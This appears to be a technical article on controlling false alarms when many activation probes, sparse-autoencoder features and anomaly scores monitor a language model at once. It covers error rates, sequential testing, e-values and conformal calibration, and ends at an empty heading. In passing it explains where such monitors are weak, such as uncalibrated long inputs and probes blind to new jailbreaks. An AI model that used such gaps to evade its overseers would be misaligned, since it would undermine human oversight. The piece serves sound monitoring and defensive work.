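# Controlling false alarms when many internal readouts of a model are monitored at once

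## Taps, readouts and false alarms: the basic ideas

Activation monitoring means reading a neural network's internal values while it runs and raising an alarm when they look unusual. Companies that operate large language models use it to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Researchers have also tried it on failures of the model itself, such as getting stuck repeating one phrase. Taking the readings adds little computation because the model has to compute the values anyway. Google DeepMind already runs such monitors on its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them.

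Readings are easy to add, so people tend to add more of them, and each one is another chance to raise a false alarm. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem and have precise terms for it. These terms matter because a promise of "one percent false alarms" means little until someone specifies what counts as one alarm, which traffic counts as normal, and whether the one percent covers a single reading or all of them together.

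### Where the readings come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. Most current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. For each token, the transformer passes a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a shared channel that each part of the network reads from and adds to.

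Two blocks in each layer do the adding. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

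$h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention block adds its output. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus the contributions of layers 1 to 20, and the stream after layer 21 is that sum plus one more contribution. Readings at layers 20 and 21 therefore draw on mostly the same numbers, and we should expect their errors to occur together. This makes it harder to work out how often at least one of them will raise a false alarm.

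A *tap* is a point inside the model where a monitor reads values, for example the residual stream after layer 20. A *readout* is a single score computed from a tap or from the model's output. *Stream* on its own means the sequence of scores that one readout produces over time, not the residual stream.

### Four kinds of readout

A linear probe is the simplest readout that needs training. It multiplies each entry of the residual stream by a weight, sums the products and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

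$$s_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

To fit a probe, engineers run labelled examples through the model, record the residual stream, and adjust the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until bad examples score high and harmless ones score low. Running the fitted probe takes very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for sending the same token through a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

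Designers often can't tell in advance which layer to read. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained probes at nearly every layer of three open models to warn of repetition loops before they begin. On one of them, Apertus, the probes at all layers separated looping from healthy responses about equally well once the response was complete, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the tokens just before a loop as the probe at the worst layer. Cunningham's group, working on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), got its best results from a probe that used all layers at once. Both findings are reasons to tap many layers.

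A sparse autoencoder gives a different kind of readout. It is a second network that re-expresses the residual stream as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active on any token. People can often attach a description to a feature, such as "mentions of passwords", though some features have no clear meaning. The readout can be the feature's value or simply whether it exceeds a cutoff. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) combined such yes-or-no features into small logical rules and ran 1,000 of the resulting classifiers alongside a language model. The model kept 97 to 98% of its normal throughput, so running a thousand readouts at once is feasible. The rules averaged about 80% accuracy across 24 test tasks, which is too low to rely on any one of them alone.

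Unlike a probe, an anomaly distance doesn't need examples of the bad behaviour. One collects residual-stream vectors at a tap during normal traffic and computes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how widely they spread in each direction. A common score for a new vector $h$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, $(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. A deviation of a given length from the mean raises the score more in a direction where normal vectors vary little. The score can detect a problem nobody thought to train for, but it does not identify the problem.

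Output statistics use only the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens have half each. Another common statistic is the negative log-probability of the token the model produced, which is large when that token was unlikely. De Negri's group averaged both over recent tokens. Predictions are unusually confident in loops, so the group treated low values as suspicious, but neither statistic warned of a loop much more often than randomly placed alarms did.

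### One response through a monitor

Suppose a model has 32 layers with three linear probes at each, one trained on deception, one on cyber misuse and one on repetition, for a total of 32 × 3 = 96 readouts. This design is invented, but the depth is realistic, since all three models in De Negri's study have 32 layers. If the model generates a 500-token reply and each probe scores every token, the reply yields 96 streams and 48,000 scores.

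The monitor then compares scores with thresholds. De Negri and colleagues flag each token that scores at or above the threshold, and the earliest flagged token is the response's first alarm. They set the threshold using healthy responses held out of training, choosing the lowest value that kept the share of these responses with any alarm within a budget, which was 5% in their main results. Each healthy response with an alarm counts once toward that budget, whether it has one flagged token or 400.

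One stray token can trigger a false alarm on a long, harmless reply. To reduce this risk, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's output over 16 neighbouring tokens during training and used a running average in deployment.

After an alarm, the operator may block the reply or pass it to a slower, more accurate check. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. A request that scores below both is let through, one that scores above both counts as an attack, and one that falls between them goes to a larger language model to decide. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested the two-stage system of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on a month of live traffic. The system's probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the full system marked 0.05% of exchanges for refusal.

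A false alarm that triggers a second check uses some extra computation, but one that triggers a refusal leaves a user without an answer. Anthropic says that its earlier classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and it lists user frustration among the drawbacks. The newer figure of 0.05% covers all refusals, including justified ones, so wrongful refusals make up at most 0.05% of traffic. Any target for false alarms has to specify what an alarm triggers, because a 5% false-alarm rate may be sensible for a first-stage probe but would make a refusal system unusable.

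### What an alarm does and does not show

A threshold on a single readout tests the *null hypothesis* that the readout is behaving as it does on normal traffic. In practice, a *calibration set* of normal examples not used in training stands in for normal traffic and shows how the scores are usually distributed. Raising an alarm means rejecting the null hypothesis on the grounds that normal traffic rarely produces such a score.

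An alarm is far from proof of harm. Kramár's group chose cyber misuse as its test case partly because malicious prompts in that area closely resemble valuable requests from people defending their own systems. The group also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. If the calibration set holds only short prompts, a probe's scores may jump when a user pastes in a huge log file. The resulting alarm is statistically correct, because the readout is not behaving as it did on the calibration set and the null hypothesis is therefore false, but the user has done nothing wrong. Statistical control limits alarms only when the null hypothesis is true, so it does not prevent this kind of nuisance alarm. The remedy is a calibration set that includes long files. The absence of an alarm also proves little, because a probe may not respond to a new kind of attack.

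Raw scores from different readouts, such as a probe score of 0.9 and a Mahalanobis distance of 40, have no common unit, so they can't be compared directly. Converting them to *p-values* puts them on a common scale. A p-value is a number, computed from the data, that falls at or below any level $u$ with probability at most $u$ when the null hypothesis is true. On normal traffic, for instance, at most 1 response in 100 has a p-value of 0.01 or less. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the response has a 1% chance of being normal, because that chance also depends on how common abnormal responses are.

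The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis holds. A monitor that fires at p-values of 0.01 or less raises at most about 100 alarms on 10,000 normal responses. *Detection power* is the probability of an alarm when something specific has changed. Power of 0.8 against one particular jailbreak means that the monitor catches, on average, 80 of 100 attempts to use it. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines power relative to a stated alternative, so a monitor with power of 0.8 against a known jailbreak may have much less against a new one.

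If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% and power of 0.8 catches 8 of them and raises about 100 alarms on the harmless responses. More than nine in ten of its alarms are therefore false. This happens even when the monitor is working correctly, because there are so many more harmless responses than harmful ones that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real catches.

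All these rates require a choice of *alarm unit*, the stretch of activity in which at most one false alarm is counted. It can be a response, a conversation, a whole task or a window of time. If five responses in a harmless 20-response conversation set off the monitor, the operator counts five false alarms if the unit is the response and one if it is the conversation.

### Counting errors over 96 readouts

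Each readout has its own null hypothesis, and the *global null* is the hypothesis that all of these nulls are true. If a jailbreak shifts the cyber probe at layer 20 but none of the other 95 readouts, the global null is false even though 95 of the 96 individual nulls are true. A monitor might only raise a general alarm, which rejects the global null, or it might also identify the readouts that appear to have changed. Identifying them is harder because the monitor can be wrong about each one.

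Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, define the usual error measures in terms of $N$, the number of readouts declared changed, and $V$, the number of those declarations that are false. In a worked example, the 96-readout monitor processes 1,000 normal responses, with the response as the alarm unit. It declares no readouts changed on 960 responses, one on each of 30, and five on each of the remaining 10. Every declaration is false because nothing has changed.

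| Measure | Definition | In the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Family-wise error rate (FWER) | Probability of at least one false declaration, $P(V \ge 1)$ | 40 of 1,000 responses, or 4% |
| Per-family error rate (PFER) | Expected number of false declarations, $E[V]$ | 30 + 50 = 80 false names, or 0.08 per response |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Expected share of declarations that are false, $E[V/\max(N,1)]$ | 4%: the share is 1 on 40 responses and 0 on the others |
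| Average run length (ARL) | Expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed | 25 responses, if alarms fall independently at 4% |

FWER and FDR agree here only because the global null is true. Suppose instead that an attack shifts eight readouts and the monitor flags ten, the right eight and two others. Under FWER, this response counts as a failure, just as it would if all ten were wrong. It contributes a false share of 0.2 to FDR and a count of 2 to PFER. An operator who shuts down a task whenever any single readout is flagged has reason to insist on FWER. An analyst who uses the list of flagged taps to locate a problem can tolerate a few wrong entries, so FDR suits that work better.

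The run length in the last row corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 4% per response, which means about 400 false alarms a day at 10,000 normal responses, even though 4% sounds strict. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that a monitor with a finite ARL is certain to raise a false alarm eventually if it runs forever on unchanged traffic. A run-length target therefore controls how often false alarms occur but cannot rule them out. How fast the error grows with more readouts and tokens depends on how strongly the readouts are correlated.

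### Evidence as a bet

The *e-value*, a newer relative of the p-value, is easiest to understand as the payoff of a bet. Ramdas and Wang imagine a Forecaster, who claims that the null hypothesis describes the data, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. Skeptic pays one dollar for a ticket whose payoff depends on what happens next. Forecaster must find the terms acceptable, so the ticket may return at most one dollar on average if the null hypothesis is true.

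Suppose a probe scores above 0.9 on 5% of normal responses. A ticket that pays 20 dollars when the score exceeds 0.9, and nothing otherwise, returns 0.05 × 20 = 1 dollar on average, so 1 dollar is a fair price. If the probe's scores have shifted so that 40% of responses exceed 0.9, the same ticket returns 8 dollars on average. A large payoff is evidence against the null hypothesis, because a fair 1-dollar bet pays 20 dollars or more with probability at most 1/20. Better tickets than this all-or-nothing one exist, but they take some care to build.

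Skeptic fixes the terms of the bet before seeing the score. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to choosing the most profitable ticket after seeing the score, one that pays 100 dollars, and nobody sells tickets on those terms. An e-value of 100 is therefore much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.01.

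## How false alarms add up across taps, tokens and repeated looks

If each of the 96 readouts is set to fire on 1% of normal responses and they err independently, about 62% of normal responses will set off at least one of them. Scoring every token adds more chances of a false alarm, and so does testing again as data accumulate or watching an agent retry a task. How much the overall false alarm rate rises depends on how often the false alarms coincide.

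### Many readouts on one response

Let $p$ be the probability that a single readout raises a false alarm on a normal response, and $n$ the number of readouts. One readout stays silent with probability $1-p$. If the readouts are independent, all of them stay silent with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 96$, the chance of no false alarm is $0.99^{96} \approx 0.38$, so the chance of at least one is about 62%. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), who trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, raise the idea of running more than 50 probes for different concepts on every interaction. At a 1% false-alarm rate each, 50 independent probes would raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of normal interactions. Stricter thresholds would reduce that figure but also detect fewer real cases, and the group's probes caught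 only about 43% of high-stakes cases even at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Without independence, the single rate $p$ only fixes a range:

$$p \;\le\; P(\text{at least one false alarm}) \;\le\; \min(1, np)$$

On 10,000 normal responses, each of the 96 readouts fires 100 times, for a total of 9,600 false alarms. The share of responses with at least one alarm can range from 1%, if all the readouts fire on the same 100 responses, to 96%, if no two ever fire on the same response. The total is 9,600 either way, so the per-family error rate is 0.96 per response regardless of how the readouts are correlated.

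If the readouts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is close to its upper bound, the sum of the individual false-alarm rates. The statistics notebook *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) points out that rare independent events hardly ever coincide, so their probabilities nearly add. With 96 readouts at 0.05% each, the upper bound is 4.8% and the independent figure is 4.7%. The combined rate can be much lower than the upper bound only if the readouts tend to fire together.

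Probes at neighbouring layers should raise false alarms together, because their inputs overlap. In the 96-readout monitor, suppose that the 32 deception probes always fired together, as did the 32 cyber probes and the 32 repetition probes. The monitor would then behave like three independent readouts, with an error of 3%. If only blocks of four neighbouring layers fired together, it would behave like 24 independent readouts, with an error of 21%. Real layers overlap less neatly, so the error probably lies between 1% and 62%. It would exceed 62%, the figure for 96 independent readouts, if false alarms coincided less often than they would by chance. This could happen because a deception probe might misfire mainly on fiction and a cyber probe mainly on code.

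Statisticians sometimes express the overlap as an *effective number of tests*, the number of independent tests that would give the same overall error. If each readout has a 1% false-alarm rate and 100 of 500 normal responses set off at least one readout, solving $1 - 0.99^m = 0.20$ gives $m \approx 22$. Sampling error alone makes any value from about 18 to 27 plausible. The number also changes with the threshold. When two scores follow a joint normal distribution and are less than perfectly correlated, the share of one score's alarms that coincide with the other's falls toward zero as both thresholds rise. An effective number measured at 1% per readout therefore tends to be too low for a monitor running at 0.05%. The effective number can also change when users start sending different kinds of text. It is useful for planning, but only the upper bound $np$ holds under every kind of dependence.

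### Many tokens in one response

A readout that scores every token can raise a false alarm at any of them. Suppose one probe exceeds its threshold on 1 normal token in 10,000. If all scores were independent, a normal 500-token reply would have a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 2,000-token reply would have an 18% chance. With all 96 readouts at that rate, the 500-token reply would produce 48,000 scores and an average of 4.8 false alarms, and 99% of such replies would have at least one.

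Token scores are far from independent. An odd paragraph raises the scores of many tokens in a row, and two neighbouring averages over 16 tokens share 15 of their 16 scores. Scores therefore cross the threshold in bursts, and fewer replies contain a crossing than the formula predicts. Longer replies still have more chances to cross the threshold, so a threshold tuned on short replies will raise too many false alarms on long ones. Setting the threshold on whole replies, as De Negri's group did, avoids the problem only if the held-out replies are about as long as those in deployment.

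### Repeating a test as the data grow

Some changes are too small to show in one response. To find them, an operator can pool a readout's scores over many responses and compare their average with the normal average. For $n$ independent scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with normal mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual statistic is

$$Z_n = \frac{(s_1-\mu)+\dots+(s_n-\mu)}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

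When nothing has changed and the scores follow a normal distribution, $Z_n$ falls outside $\pm 1.96$ with probability 5%. This probability applies to a single value of $n$ fixed in advance. If an operator recomputes $Z_n$ after every response and raises an alarm the first time it leaves the range, the probability of a false alarm is much higher.

Medical statisticians worked out how repeated looks add false alarms in drug trials, where results arrive patient by patient. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, remarked that almost no investigator could run a trial for years without checking the results. They estimated that someone who tests every six months during a three-year trial and publishes at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 15% chance of a false positive.

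*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) tabulates the error. The figures below for 10 to 100 tests come from the part of that work reproduced in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003). The figure for 1,000 tests comes from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). The column for independent tests is calculated with the formula above.

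| Tests at the 5% level | Independent tests | Accumulating normal data | Accumulating yes-or-no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | – |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 53% | – |

The yes-or-no column describes a test of whether a coin is fair, repeated after every toss. Its values are lower partly because no result from five or fewer tosses is extreme enough to reject fairness at 5%, so the first five tests cannot raise a false alarm. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated this case with 10,000 sequences for each entry and found false alarm rates of 5.7% for 10 tosses, 22.7% for 100 and 26% for 150. For continuous data, the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulated 10,000 trials of a treatment with no effect. Testing after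 every 30 patients, up to 300, produced a false alarm in 19% of the trials.

Repeated tests produce fewer false alarms than independent ones because they share data. $Z_{50}$ and $Z_{51}$ have 50 scores in common, so they almost always agree. In general, the correlation between $Z_m$ and a later $Z_n$ is $\sqrt{m/n}$. The error still tends to one because this correlation falls toward zero as $n$ grows. Between $n = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$ it is only 0.1, so the later test is nearly independent of the earlier one and has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. The same happens at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and at every further hundredfold increase. Because each nearly independent test requires many times more data than the last, the error climbs slowly, by 18 percentage points from 10 tests to 100 and by about 16 more from 100 to 1,000.

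Raising the threshold delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, $|Z_n|$ keeps returning to about $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}$, which grows extremely slowly but without limit. It will therefore eventually cross any fixed threshold, whether 3 or 5.

Clinical trials that test accumulating data repeatedly can limit false alarms by using a stricter significance level at each test. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson with explaining this remedy to clinicians in a two-page note. For ten planned tests, a level of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall error at 5%. Dividing 5% by ten would give 0.5%, about twice as strict as necessary, because it ignores the overlap in data between tests. The correct level depends on the number of tests, and Pocock stresses that the organisers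 must fix that number beforehand. For 20 tests, his level is 0.75%. A monitor on a deployed model has no last response, so the number of tests can't be fixed in advance.

Stopping at the first alarm also distorts the estimate of how much has changed. In another simulation from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true treatment effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53. An analyst who estimates the size of a shift at the moment of the alarm should expect a similar exaggeration.

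### An experiment on judges that drift

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect of repeated testing in a pipeline for evaluating language models. Companies often have one model, the judge, score another model's answers, and treat falling scores as a sign that their product has become worse. But scores may also fall because the judge has changed, for example after a silent update. To detect this, Li had the current judge repeatedly re-score items from a fixed set of 200 that people had rated. The typical gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings should stay the same unless the judge changes.

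The items came from the datasets HelpSteer2, which has assistant answers rated on five criteria, and TL;DR, which has summaries rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items. After every fifth item, the judge re-scored one item drawn at random from the fixed set, which gave about 240 readings per stream. For each dataset, Li ran 60 streams in which the judge never changed and fed the same readings to three detectors.

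The first was a rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice. At every new reading, it compares the average of the most recent readings with the original average at the 5% level. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the TL;DR streams. An older method, Page–Hinkley, adds up deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the sum has risen far enough above its lowest point. Li set its threshold using 60 separate streams without drift, and its false-alarm rates were 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR. An e-process had a rate of 3% on both datasets, against a limit of 10%.

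An e-process extends the bet between Forecaster and Skeptic over time. Skeptic starts with 1 dollar and stakes all current wealth on a new fair bet at each reading, using only earlier readings to choose the terms. If nothing has changed, the wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it *ever* reaches $c$ dollars is at most $1/c$. On HelpSteer2, Li ran ten e-processes, one for each direction of change on each of the five criteria, and raised an alarm when any of them reached 100 dollars. The overall probability of a false alarm is therefore at most $10 \times 1/100$, or 10%, no matter how many times one looks.

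The e-process had a lower false-alarm rate and still detected real changes. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model on HelpSteer2, the e-process detected the change in 97% of streams and Page–Hinkley in 8%. The z-test detected it in 73% and had already raised a false alarm before the change in the remaining 27%. The e-process was slower, with a median delay of 498 items compared with 130 for the z-test. On TL;DR, the e-process detected the same replacement in 83% of streams.

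The z-test's 75% error rate is higher than the 37% to 53% that Pocock's figures would suggest for 240 tests on accumulating data. The rolling window is one likely reason. Once it has moved past the old readings, the test has a new 5% chance of a false alarm, so these chances come at a steady rate instead of becoming less frequent. The 75% depends on the window's width and the number of criteria tested, so other monitors will have different rates.

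Li's experiment monitored a judge's scores, not a model's internals. Unusually, the expected gap under its null hypothesis is also known exactly, because the judge's original scores for all 200 items are on record and the draws are random. An activation monitor has to estimate what is normal from a sample, and its successive token scores depend on one another. The experiment used only 60 streams per dataset, all drawn from one stored set of scores, and 2 false alarms in 60 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The work is a single-author preprint. It gives good evidence that fixed-level tests fail under continuous use, but the 3% false-alarm rate can't be assumed to hold for activation monitoring without a new test.

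### Many attempts at one task

An agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out a task) may call the model many times or start over after a failure. If any alarm sends the whole task to a reviewer, the error rate that matters is the chance of at least one false alarm per task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates this chance for a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate at each opportunity to raise an alarm. If the opportunities are independent, the chance is 23% with five opportunities, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

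Retries are rarely independent, because they share the same instructions and often the same files. If an unusual file sets off a probe once, it may well do so on every attempt. With ten attempts and a 5% false alarm rate on each, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Gao concludes that the rate per task cannot be inferred from the rate per attempt, no matter how many individual attempts are tested. To measure the rate per task, one has to collect complete normal tasks and count how many contain an alarm.

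### Choosing the best layer after seeing the results

False alarms also multiply while engineers are designing the monitor. They typically try several types of probe at many layers with a range of thresholds, then keep the combination with the best results. If they report the false-alarm rate on the same data they used to choose the combination, it will usually be lower than the true rate.

Suppose that the probes at 32 layers all have a true false-alarm rate of 5%, and an engineer tests each on 200 normal responses. Each probe fires 10 times on average, but the counts vary by chance. If the layers err independently, the lowest count is typically about 4. The engineer selects that probe and reports a false-alarm rate of 2%, but in deployment it will fire on 5% of normal responses. The gap is smaller when layers are correlated, because their counts tend to be high or low together. Choosing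 the layer with the highest measured detection rate overstates detection in the same way. Searching can still be worthwhile, because some layers give much better warning than others, but the final error rate has to be measured on responses that were not used in the search.

Gao describes a way to set a threshold that meets its false-alarm budget with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. That confidence applies to one threshold on one population of traffic, not jointly to several groups of tasks, alarm policies or redeployments. If an operator certifies 20 thresholds separately at 95%, an average of one may miss its budget. *Multiple significance tests* gives the equivalent calculation for 20 independent tests at the 5% level, with one false positive expected and a 64% chance of at least one. Retuning the monitor every month after looking at the previous month's alarms also adds to the number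 of thresholds, even though only one is active at a time.

### Which error to limit

An operator who halts an agent's run at the first flag should limit the chance of any false flag during the whole run (the family-wise error rate), because further false flags on the same run do no additional harm. Keeping that rate at 5% over ten attempts, however the attempts depend on each other, requires a rate of 0.5% per attempt. The allowed error rate must also be divided among readouts, and some rules for dividing it waste less of it than others.

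For a review queue, the false discovery rate fits better, counting each flagged response, rather than each readout, as one declaration. If 5 of 50 flagged responses turn out to be harmless, the reviewers have lost a little time and still found 45 real cases. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* gives an example from brain imaging, where researchers test about 16,000 small regions for activity and one or two false positives would probably do no harm. On a day with no harmful responses, however, every flag is a false alarm, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of any false alarm, and limiting it means limiting the chance that the queue has any entries.

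The per-family error rate makes staff time easier to plan because it is the expected number of false alarms. If a team can examine 200 false alarms a day and the model produces a million normal responses a day, the monitor may flag at most 0.02% of them. This calculation holds even when alarms are correlated, because expected counts still add up. But it only controls the average. If a popular programming tool changes its log format, thousands of harmless prompts could set off the same probe in one afternoon, and the team would fall behind even though the long-run average was correct.

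For a monitor that runs indefinitely, the average run length is another possible target, but it conflicts with controlling the false discovery rate.

### A million normal responses

A false-alarm rate of 1% per response produces 10,000 false alarms in a million normal responses. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

The share of false alarms in the resulting queue depends on how common harm is. Suppose the monitor catches 43% of harmful responses, the share of high-stakes cases that McKenzie and colleagues detected at this false-alarm rate. If the same traffic also includes 100 harmful responses, 99.6% of the queue is false. With 10,000 harmful responses, the false share falls to 70% at the same threshold. A fixed false-alarm rate therefore does not fix the false discovery rate, and rarer harm requires a stricter threshold to keep that rate the same.

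McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter and sending selected cases to a larger language model. If the larger model wrongly confirmed 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, 100 would remain. That estimate assumes the larger model errs no more often on the probe's mistakes than on other normal responses. One of the group's false alarms was a harmless sentence about a food delivery that mentioned an emergency exit, and a larger model that also reacted to the word "emergency" would confirm the mistake. Operators therefore need to measure the error of the two stages together.

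When a monitor uses a strict threshold without a second check, its false-alarm rate is hard to measure. The staffing example allowed a rate of 0.02%, or 1 normal response in 5,000. At that rate, a calibration set of 500 normal responses would produce 0.1 false alarms on average, far too few to show whether the monitor meets that limit.

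## Turning each readout's scores into calibrated evidence

An engineer can compare scores on different scales by ranking each one among the scores that the same readout gave on normal responses. If a probe score of 0.9 would rank third highest among 1,000 normal responses and a Mahalanobis distance of 40 would rank fiftieth, the probe score is stronger evidence of a change. Ranking works for any distribution of scores, but an engineer cannot tell from 1,000 calibration responses whether a score is much rarer than 1 in 1,000. This limit soon matters for a monitor with 96 readouts, because each readout must raise false alarms very rarely to keep the monitor's overall rate low.

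### P-values from ranks

Suppose a readout gives scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ on $n$ calibration responses and $S$ on a new response, and high scores are suspicious. The *conformal p-value* of the new response is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}$$

If 4 of 999 calibration responses score at least as high as the new one, then $p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005$. The 1 in the numerator counts the new response itself. Without it, a score above the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero, which no finite sample can justify.

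The p-value is valid if the $n+1$ scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Scores from independent responses to the same traffic are exchangeable. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives the proof. All $(n+1)!$ orderings of the scores are equally likely, and $n!$ of them put the new score at any particular rank, so each rank has probability $1/(n+1)$. The new score is therefore among the $k$ highest with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is the probability that $p \le k/(n+1)$. Ties can only make the p-value larger, so they do not cause extra false alarms.

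Exchangeability fails if traffic changes after calibration or if engineers calibrate a probe on its training examples. Training lowers the scores of the harmless examples in that set, so the scores of new harmless responses look unusually high by comparison.

With $n$ calibration responses, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. Suppose an operator wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm per response and divides that 1% equally among the 96 readouts (the Bonferroni correction). Each readout may then fire only at p-values of $0.01/96$ or less, about 0.0104%. This requires $n+1$ to be at least 9,600, so the calibration set needs at least 9,599 responses; with fewer, the monitor could never raise an alarm, however extreme the scores.

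Farran adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the rank, which makes the p-value exactly uniform under the null hypothesis and allows values below $1/(n+1)$. This doesn't remove the need for data. With 999 calibration responses, a score above all of them would pass the 0.0104% limit only when the random number fell below about 0.104, so the same extreme response would set off an alarm at random, about one time in ten.

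### Certifying a threshold

The guarantee for a conformal p-value holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so an operator with one particular set can have a false-alarm rate above the nominal level. Suppose many operators each collect 200 independent normal responses and raise an alarm when $p \le 0.05$, which happens when a score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score. Their average false-alarm rate is just under 5%, but individual rates mostly lie between about 2.5% and 8%, and about 45% of the operators exceed 5%.

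Gao sets a threshold that meets a false-alarm budget $\alpha$ except with a small probability $\delta$. The simplest version collects $m$ independent normal units and puts the threshold at their highest score. Let $t_\alpha$ be the score that a normal unit exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The threshold is too low only if all $m$ calibration scores happened to fall below $t_\alpha$, and for continuous scores that has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives

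$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For $\alpha = \delta = 5\%$, 58 units just miss, because $0.95^{58} = 0.051$, and 59 are enough, because $0.95^{59} = 0.048$.

With more calibration responses, the operator can use a lower threshold and detect more. If the threshold is the $r$-th highest of $m$ continuous scores, its true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $r$ and $m-r+1$. Gao picks the largest $r$ for which the upper $1-\delta$ quantile of that distribution stays within the false-alarm budget. For a 5% budget and 95% confidence, the threshold can be the second-highest score with 93 responses and the fifth-highest with 200. Only 4 of the 200 responses score above the fifth-highest, so the operator has to aim for a rate of about 2% to keep the true rate within 5% at that confidence.

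| False-alarm limit for one readout | Units before a conformal p-value can reach it | Units to certify it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1% shared among 96 readouts | 9,599 | 28,758 |

To be 95% confident in all 96 thresholds at once, an operator could also divide $\delta$ by 96, which raises the last entry to about 72,600 units.

When there are too few independent normal units for calibration, Gao's procedure sets no threshold and the monitor abstains. This happened on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that carry out web tasks, where Gao had 23 such units and even a 10% limit requires 29. Gao did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

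An alarm must require a score strictly above the threshold. If a sparse-autoencoder feature stays at zero on all 59 calibration responses, the highest calibration score, and therefore the threshold, is zero. A monitor that also fired at scores equal to the threshold would then fire on every response in which the feature was inactive.

### Why 500 tokens are not 500 units

Ten 500-token responses give 5,000 calibration scores per readout, but only ten independent chances to include a rare kind of response. Suppose that 1 normal response in 100 contains a pasted log file that raises the probe's score on every token. The probability that none of the ten calibration responses contains such a file is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. In that case, the threshold is below the scores that log files produce, and about 1% of normal tokens exceed it. Using $m = 5{,}000$ in the formula would give a certified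 false-alarm rate of 0.06% per token, about one-seventeenth of the actual rate.

Engineers reduce each response to one number, usually its highest token score, so that each response counts once in calibration. When alarms are raised per task and an agent may attempt each task ten times, Gao takes the highest score over the safe attempts, so each task supplies one calibration score. Each conversation also supplies one score, because a user's unusual files or writing style can affect every reply.

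Gao also points out that exchangeability is not enough to certify a threshold. Exchangeable scores can all be high or all be low together, in which case 59 of them may provide little more information than one. Certification requires that the calibration units be drawn independently from one population and that new units come from the same population.

### P-values that share a calibration set

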